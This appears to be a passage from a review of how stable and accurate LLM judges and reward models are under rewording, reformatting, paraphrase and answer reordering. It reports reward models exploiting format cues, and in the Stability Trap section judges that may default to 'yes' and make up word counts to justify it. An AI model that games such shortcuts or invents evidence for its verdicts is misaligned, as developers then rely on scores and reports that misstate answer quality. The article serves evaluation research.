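Chen and colleagues point out that the study includes no harmless edits and that it counts the edited answer as worse without having human annotators judge it. A reward model trained only on such pairs could therefore improve on the test by marking down any unusual description, even a correct one. It could also learn to recognise the editing model's style of error and still miss the mistakes that chatbots make on their own. To rule out these possibilities, a tester would need harmless rewordings of the same answers and a human-labelled sample of naturally occurring errors.

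## Do scores hold when only the wording or format changes?

A grader that marks down every unusual phrase will catch many damaged answers, but it will also lower the scores of good answers because of their style. Testers look for this fault with edits that should not affect the score. They reword the grader's instructions, rewrite the answer, or add material the grader should ignore. The main objection to these tests is that an edit may change the meaning, in which case the grader may be right to change its score.

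### Rewording the instructions

The 2026 rebuild of *JudgeSense* gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. For coherence, one instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another includes the question "How coherent is the following text?" The loss from rewording is the repeat baseline minus the agreement across the two wordings.

| Task | What the judge chooses | Items | Average loss |
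|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A grade from 1 to 5 for a summary | 250 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | Yes or no for a statement | 250 | 0.057 |
| Preference | The better of two answers | 130 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | The better of two passages | 250 | 0.034 |

A loss of 0.181 means rewording changed the grades of about 18 more summaries per 100 than repetition did. When the judges are grouped by vendor, only the losses on coherence and factuality are significantly above the study's threshold of 0.02.

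Judges differed widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.180, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.298 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. The newer model was steadier in the Gemini pair, but Llama 4 Scout lost more (0.330) than the older Llama 3.3 70B (0.220). In the Qwen3 family, losses on relevance did not follow model size. The model with 14 billion parameters lost 0.004, while those with 8 and 32 billion lost 0.032 and 0.036. Most of the 25 judges are small or mid-sized, and none comes from OpenAI.

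### Why five grades are less stable than two

A small shift in the judge's assessment can change the score at more points on a scale with more grades. A five-grade scale has four boundaries that the shift can cross, compared with one for a choice between two options.

To measure the effect of the scale's width, *JudgeSense* relabelled grades 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", then recalculated the loss on coherence. It fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still somewhat larger than the loss on factuality. The width of the scale therefore accounts for about three fifths of the original loss, although a different dividing line would give a different share. Most of the changed grades had moved by only one point.

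The low loss on relevance could therefore mean either that the judges were stable or that choosing between two passages was too coarse a test to show their instability.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B with five wordings of each instruction and found a similar problem. Raw agreement was higher on yes-or-no questions than on longer scales (0.32 against 0.14), but after correction for chance it was lower (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 against 0.28). The corrected comparison has its own weakness, because kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same.

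### Did the instructions ask for the same thing?

*JudgeSense* automatically checks the possible answers and their direction, but it reports that nobody rated whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. It prints all twenty instructions, which are short and similar enough that large differences in meaning seem unlikely.

Subasic and colleagues had three annotators rate how far each pair of instructions required the same task. The average was 76 out of 100, so the annotators saw some differences. In a second experiment, ten people scored answers under the same reworded instructions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. They should have disagreed much more if the wordings had asked for very different things. The LLM judges averaged only 0.40 across the wordings, compared with 0.89 across identical runs. (The paper's text also gives 0.24 for the judges, but its table averages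 0.40.)

Stability varied across judges and tasks. Kappa was 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5 when it checked whether answers followed from the evidence, and 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B when it checked correctness. On open-ended answers scored from 1 to 10, all five judges had kappas between 0.20 and 0.42, partly because this kappa treats a one-point change as complete disagreement.

Subasic and colleagues call the problem universal across older and newer models. They base this on a comparison of GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's, which agreed well on objective tasks but poorly on summaries. This doesn't show how often GPT-5.1's own scores changed when the wording changed.

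The May 2026 study of safety policies by Weng and colleagues had the strictest check of meaning. Three annotators certified that each rewrite preserved six properties of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the burden of proof. The rewrites still changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than reruns did. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front had the largest effect of any rewrite on three of the four smaller judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, changed no more verdicts after certified rewrites than after reruns.

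Weng and colleagues class 31 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes as unreasonable because they occurred on clear-cut cases after certified rewrites. Half the cases were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite were certified, so changes spread evenly across cases and rewrites would put 30 per cent in this class. The 31 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of a fault.

Rewording a prompt can easily change the judge's method too. In June 2026, Yagubyan gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two supposedly equivalent prompts for ten questions, with 20 runs of each. According to *JudgeSense*, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. Majority verdicts vary little by chance, so the prompts probably caused most of these changes. However, the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording alone may not be responsible.

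Developers can make a grader's scores depend less on one prompt wording by combining verdicts from several wordings. Subasic and colleagues report that a selective version of this method gave 86 per cent of the benefit of using all five wordings, at about twice the cost of a single prompt rather than five times the cost.

### Changing the layout, wording or length of an answer

In March 2026, Dev and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro) by editing the answers instead of the instructions. Three of their four benchmarks used harmless edits of this kind, and the fourth used the edited agent records described earlier. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

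| Edit | Student essays (PERSUADE) | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Security risks (FORTRESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter version | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |

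Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than wording changes, but this was true on HarmBench and not on FORTRESS. On HarmBench, all three layout edits scored below the identical copies, while the paraphrases scored slightly above them. On FORTRESS, paraphrases scored 26 points below the identical copies, and no layout edit scored more than 11 points below. On the essays, most edits scored better than the copies, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Each test used only about ten answers, so a single answer could move one judge's result by ten points.

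The percentages also measure accuracy, not stability, because the test does not use the verdict on the unedited answer. Comparing each edit with the identical copies partly corrects for this.

The size of the errors on the essays is more informative than the number of exact matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.4 points on identical copies, 1.2 after paraphrasing and 1.3 after changes to blank lines. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 1.1 on copies to 0.8 on paraphrases. (The paper's text puts Gemini's exact matches on paraphrased essays at 40 per cent, but its table has no judge below 50.)

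Gemini 3 Pro checked the edits, and people reviewed them and made no corrections on these three benchmarks. But the essay benchmark grades writing quality, so preserving the facts isn't enough. GPT-4o mini may well write better than a school pupil, in which case its paraphrase deserves a higher score. The longer versions also contain extra explanation, which can improve an answer. Adding length without content is difficult, as Chen and colleagues found when their padding changed the meaning of scientific sentences.

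### Reward models that lose their ranking

In March 2025, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues) tested whether ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer after 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, the collection of better and worse answers. Comparing rankings partly answers the objection about meaning. Putting an answer in quotation marks may make its style slightly worse, but if both answers are put in quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

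Accuracy fell for both small and large models, sometimes to below 50 per cent. Deliberately misleading edits usually lowered it the most. One added the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. Natural changes such as paraphrases and typing errors also caused large falls. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

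In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the final result appears in a box in every right answer and under the heading "# Answer" in every wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The model had evidently been using the format as a clue, so its original score overstated its ability to judge mathematics.

Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. The results are more reliable for edits made from fixed templates, such as the added comments and the swapped formats, because these edits do not change the answer's content.

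### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrase

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a question x, an answer y with target score s, and a paraphrase y′, training minimises the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α × (RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))²

RM is the model's score. The first term penalises wrong scores and the second penalises a difference between the two versions. The weight α was 10 in the main experiment. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

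| Part of RewardBench | Standard training, original | Standard training, edited | New training, original | New training, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On ordinary chat, the drop in accuracy caused by the edits shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, but 3.1 points of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items. On safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, even though the new model was less accurate on both the original and the edited items. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few safety examples.

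Training on paraphrases did not always help with paraphrases. The fall they caused shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points on Chat Hard and grew from 4.9 to 5.5 on reasoning, so the gains in those categories came from other kinds of edit. Wu and colleagues take those gains as evidence that the training generalises. The training may also have made the model less responsive overall, since a model can reduce the second term by giving all answers similar scores, and the lower accuracy on original items is consistent with that. Still, when Wu and colleagues used both reward models to select or train on a chatbot's answers, Llama 3 70B preferred the results from the new one in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

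In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (June 2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues trained for sensitivity as well as stability. They used answers with one quality deliberately improved or worsened, and pairs of answers labelled as ties because both had been attached to an unrelated question. They warn that paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content. Using unrelated questions avoids this problem because the answers don't have to be rewritten again.

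With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. The model also did better than the comparison models on 21 of 23 edits in a reproduction of *reWordBench*. A reward model can therefore become more stable without losing accuracy, although this one's accuracy was still about a fifth lower on edited items than on the originals.

### Rewritten peer reviews

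*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) examines graders that assess peer reviews of scientific papers. Language models rewrote 674 human reviews into 4,044 new versions meant to keep every judgment and argument. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 measures, such as fairness, analytical depth and constructiveness, taken from four earlier studies.

Scores shifted significantly on 23 of the 29 measures, and only seven measures passed an equivalence test (one did both). Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same classification for 24 measures. The direction of the shift depended on the measure. One overall score out of 100 rose by 5.6 points on average, while a score for analytical depth fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The depth score comes from a method that compares each review with one written by a person, so its judge may have scored rewrites lower because they looked less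 like the human text.

Three graduate students checked 50 pairs, with two of them rating each pair. In 94 per cent of their ratings, they judged that both versions would give the paper's author equivalent feedback. Faulty rewrites can't explain the largest shifts. If only 6 per cent of rewrites had changed the content, their scores would have had to fall by about 20 points each on the ten-point scale to lower the average by 1.2.

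The small number of passes is harder to interpret because the limit for each measure was a fifth of the standard deviation of its own score changes, which gives erratic measures wider limits. A measure that counts the insights in a review passed with an average change of 0.36 insights and a standard deviation of 5.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure of importance and relevance failed with an average change of 0.048, because its standard deviation was 0.15. Passing also doesn't show that individual reviews keep their scores.

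The analysis also treats the roughly six rewrites of each review as independent, which overstates the evidence. The reported p-values for measures from three of the four sources are consistent with about 950 pairs, not 4,044. These problems make the borderline classifications less certain but don't cast doubt on the largest shifts.

### Pictures that the judge should ignore

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges in September 2026 on 200 sentences containing phrases that can be figurative or literal. "Kicked the bucket", for example, can mean that someone died or that someone's foot hit a bucket, and the rest of the sentence usually makes clear which. The judges chose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. Some inputs included a picture of the meaning used in the sentence, and others a picture of the opposite meaning.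 The instructions told the judges to ignore the picture.

The table gives the percentage of changed labels for some of the judges. The last column is a control that kept the picture and removed only the instruction to ignore it.

| Judge | Matching picture added | Contradicting picture added | Instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
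| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.5 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.0 | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| Average of all thirteen | 20.5 | 19.4 | 11.6 |

The objection about meaning is weak here, because the sentence never changed and the instructions excluded the picture from consideration. The judges didn't simply follow the pictures, since when the two pictures led to different labels, the difference was towards the meaning shown in only 37 per cent of cases.

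Swapping one picture for the other changed 17.1 per cent of labels, nearly as many as adding a picture did. The swap should have changed very few if, as Omar and colleagues conclude, the presence of a picture matters and its content doesn't. A more likely explanation is that many labels were borderline and almost any change to the input could change them. The human annotators were unanimous on only 59.5 per cent of the sentences. Among the seven judges that came closest to replacing a human annotator, 71 per cent of the differences did not cross the line between figurative and literal.

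Some of the changes may also be noise. Omar and colleagues tested deleting an instruction, but they report no baseline from repeating the identical input. Both pictures also showed a meaning of the phrase, so the experiment doesn't establish what a completely unrelated picture would do.

Adding a picture hardly changed these judges' average accuracy. They agreed with the human majority on 54.4 per cent of labels without a picture, 53.7 per cent with a matching one and 54.7 per cent with a contradicting one. Individual labels did change, but changes that corrected a label offset changes that made a correct one wrong. The same may have happened with the safety judges tested by Alloula and colleagues, whose average accuracy also hardly changed when they received irrelevant text. The two studies therefore don't show which group is steadier.

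## Is a stable grader also an accurate one?

A tester can measure a grader's stability without knowing the correct score for any answer. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which are expensive and contain errors. Some researchers without labels therefore use consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. Others reply that a grader can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

### Testing a grader without labels

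In December 2025, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced Sage, a test with 650 questions and no human labels. Each question has six answers. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, and each time picks the better answer or declares a tie. Sage calculates two measures for each question and averages them over all the questions:

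intra-pair instability = (number of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts) ÷ 15

total order violation = smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever answer is shown first. Its instability on these three pairs is zero, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing the preference between C and A gives the ranking A, B, C. That changes two verdicts, one for each presentation order, so the total order violation is 2.

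The easy version of Sage uses answers from six models of very different ability, and the hard version uses six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of 13 judges on both, with an instability of 0.072 on the easy version and 0.250 on the hard one. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.221 and 0.573.

Total order violation adds little to what instability measures. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so instability accounts for 3.75 (0.250 × 15) of Gemini 2.5 Pro's average total order violation of 4.08 on the hard version. Sage therefore mostly measures whether a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers.

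One argument for such a test is its low cost. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run costs less than $7, while paying people to make the same comparisons would cost about $82,000. They also argue that human labels are unreliable, because 20 graduate students had an instability of 0.332 on a sample of the hard questions. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so this figure measures disagreement between people. It isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.250, because the same model judged both orders.

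### What a correlation across 13 judges means

Feng and colleagues checked Sage by comparing its scores for the judges with the judges' error rates on two labelled benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Labelled benchmark | Correlation of errors with instability | Correlation of errors with total order violation |
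|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.890 | 0.879 |

The judges were three Gemini models, three Qwen3 models, three DeepSeek models, GPT-5-Chat, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The LLMBar result is more convincing than the RewardBench 2 result. LLMBar's adversarial part pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that looks more appealing, so a judge that consistently preferred the more appealing answer would score badly. Surface shortcuts can raise a judge's score on RewardBench 2 to some extent, and 599 of Sage's questions also come from that benchmark.

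Thirteen judges is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The 95 per cent interval around 0.802 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and it should be wider because nine of the judges come from three developers.

The opposing view is that stability places no limit on how badly a grader can fail. Chen and colleagues' independence proof, which uses artificial graders, supports this view. It is still consistent with the correlation, because the proof concerns which graders are possible and the correlation describes 13 that developers have built. Similarly, a tall person can weigh less than a short one, although height and weight are correlated.

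General ability probably explains much of the correlation. The 13 judges range from small, old models to some of the strongest of 2025, and a capable model is more likely both to pick the better answer and to pick it again when the order changes. A grader that is stable for another reason may not be accurate. By Sage's formulas, a program that always declares a tie gets a perfect score, and so does one that always prefers the longer answer.

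The correlation supports only a rough guess about a single new grader. If stability and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.80 means the steadier of two randomly chosen graders is also the more accurate about 80 per cent of the time. At 0.89, it is about 86 per cent. That is useful for making a shortlist, but a developer can't use it to work out what share of the new grader's verdicts are right. The guess is also less reliable when the graders are of similar ability, just as AlpacaEval's rankings became unreliable for similar chatbots.

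The correlation also does not show that making a particular judge steadier will make it more accurate. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training, for instance, made a reward model steadier on safety items but less accurate. Feng and colleagues lowered instability by 16.1 per cent by having judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. They call this a performance boost, but the figure measures only consistency.

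### Instability proves errors, but stability doesn't rule them out

Feng and colleagues also give a logical argument for Sage. If the correct preferences form a consistent ranking, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to make its own preferences consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.08 such changes out of 30 verdicts on the hard version, so at least 13.6 per cent of its verdicts were wrong.

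The share of verdicts that change under preserving edits sets only a minimum for a grader's error rate. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader judges 100 items before and after an edit that preserves the correct verdict, and its verdict changes on 20 of them. Exactly one verdict in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are errors. In the other 80 pairs, both verdicts could be right or both wrong, so the grader's error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

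A poor stability result is enough to reject a grader for a task that needs high accuracy, while a good result only justifies further testing. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in a two-stage procedure in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They first add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's instructions and fit a statistical model that separates the effect of the wording from the quality of each answer. They compare the judge with human raters only if it passes this stage.

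In the first stage, "quality" means whatever consistently changes the judge's scores. A judge that scored answers by length would easily pass this stage, so the comparison with people is essential.

### Steady under repetition or under reordering?

The link between stability and accuracy depends heavily on the kind of stability. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. For 17 of them, it gives the repeat agreement, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, and the agreement with benchmark labels (kappa). Ranking the judges by these published figures gives the following correlations:

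| Kind of stability | Correlation with kappa on JudgeBench | Correlation with kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Few changes when the answers swap places | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Same verdict when the input is repeated | 0.37 | 0.02 |

JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct, while MT-Bench's record human preferences. On both, judges that were more stable under reordering tended to be more accurate, as in Sage, but repeat agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement of the 17 judges on JudgeBench (0.979), but its kappa was only 0.289, and it changed its verdict on 36.7 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

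A likely reason is that all the judges ran at temperature 0, where repetition mainly reveals small computational differences. A judge that can't tell two answers apart may pick the first one every time, and swapping the answers reveals this.

A smaller study from September 2026 found the same mismatch in judges that score single answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score every time on 97.3 per cent of answers, and Qwen on 92.3 per cent. But Llama's scores differed from the mean of nine human ratings by an average of 27.7 points, compared with 18.6 for Qwen. Llama mostly erred by consistently scoring answers too high, which repeated scoring cannot reveal. Results from two small, old judges can't establish a general trend,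 but they show that a judge can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still be inaccurate.

Even measures that go beyond repeating the same input can rank judges differently. Feng and colleagues also checked whether the answer a judge preferred in a direct comparison was the one it had scored higher individually. On Sage's easy version, GPT-5-Chat ranked first on this check, with 77.7 per cent agreement, but only seventh for stability under reordering. GPT-4o-mini ranked second on the check and eleventh under reordering. A developer choosing a judge for its "consistency" could therefore pick a different one depending on the measure.

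### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also repeat its verdict while changing its reasons. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, January 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B. The models judged whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed instructions, such as a word limit or a motivational tone. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature 0, giving a justification and then a yes or no.

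Average agreement between verdicts was above 99 per cent for every group of instructions. To compare the reasons, a program extracted the main evidence from each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped equivalent ones. The table shows the average share of runs in the largest group:

| What the judge checked | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
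| The career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
| The career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The review has at least two project examples | 96% |

In the word-limit checks, the judges typically reported a different count from run to run. Shergadwala suspects they may default to "yes" and make up a count to support it. In that case, their stable verdicts would hide that they can't do the check.

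The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A 150-word review is within the limit whether the judge counts 145 or 155 words, but the program treats even counts of 155 and 156 as different reasons. Two runs that quote different energetic verbs may both give good evidence that a statement is action-oriented. The experiment measured stability, not whether the verdicts were right.

The tester could distinguish these possibilities with an edit that should change the verdict, such as lengthening a review from 150 to 250 words. A judge that makes a rough but useful estimate of length would change its verdict to "no", while one that returns "yes" by default would not. For the word limit itself, Shergadwala sensibly recommends counting the words with ordinary code.

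### Does instability on an item predict an error?

A developer who can afford only limited human checking may need to know which verdicts to check more than how accurate the grader is overall. Averages don't help much with this, because inconsistency is often concentrated in certain items. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (April 2026) found circular preferences, like the A, B and C example, in fewer than 5 per cent of cases on average for each judge. But between 33 and 50 per cent of documents had at least one, and for Mistral Small the rate on a single document reached 30.4 per cent.

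The simplest way to look for unreliable items is to repeat the question. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this in July 2026 by having three GPT-4.1 models answer difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times each. The majority answer tended to be correct more often when a model's answers agreed more, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

The full GPT-4.1 model was the most consistent on the science questions, but its accuracy rose the least when its answers agreed. At least 80 per cent of its answers agreed in 77 per cent of cases. The majority answer was right in 52 per cent of those cases, compared with 48 per cent overall, so high agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a grader can also repeat the same error.

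Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, added controlled edits in October 2026. Their method estimates the risk that the majority verdict of a panel of judges is wrong, without using labels. It combines three signals:

- how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split (u)
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' responses predict (c)
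- how much the preferences shift when the answers swap places or the rubric changes (s)

Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other items, and the risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)]^(1/3)

For one item, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. The panel chose the wrong answer by three votes to two.

The table compares this score with two simpler signals: the split in the judges' votes and the uncertainty of their average confidence. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

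| Benchmark | Items tested | Edits used? | Split in votes | Average confidence | Combined risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | Order | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 4,000 | No | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 5,617 | No | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 83 | Order and rubric | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 40 | Order and rubric | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
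| Average | | | 0.629 | 0.673 | 0.702 |

Each vote comes from a different judge. On LLMBar and LLMEval², the panel was OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 30B, Llama 4 Scout, Granite 4.1 30B and a Llama 3 70B model adapted for tool use. The other three benchmarks used existing verdicts from panels of 6 or 17 judges.

An average of 0.702 is well above guessing but far from reliable. If a developer accepted only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk, 14.7 per cent of those accepted would be wrong on average, compared with 17.4 per cent if the developer chose the half by average confidence and 26.9 per cent if the developer accepted every verdict.

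The risk score can also flag a possible error when all the judges agree. On one Chatbot Arena item, the panel voted unanimously for the wrong answer, so the split in votes could not flag the error. But swapping the order of the answers shifted the judges' preferences more than on almost any other item, and the risk score was 0.967. Among items with identical votes from the same judges, the score had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.610 for average confidence.

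The edits may account for some of the improvement over average confidence, which was 0.02 to 0.08 on the three benchmarks with edits and less than 0.01 on the other two. But the largest gains were on the two smallest test sets, where results varied widely between random splits of the data. Ba and colleagues don't report the score with the third signal removed. The simpler signals used only the judges' responses to the original input, while the combined score used responses to up to six versions of it. Averaging the judges' confidence over the same versions would show whether measuring the shifts adds anything beyond the extra responses.
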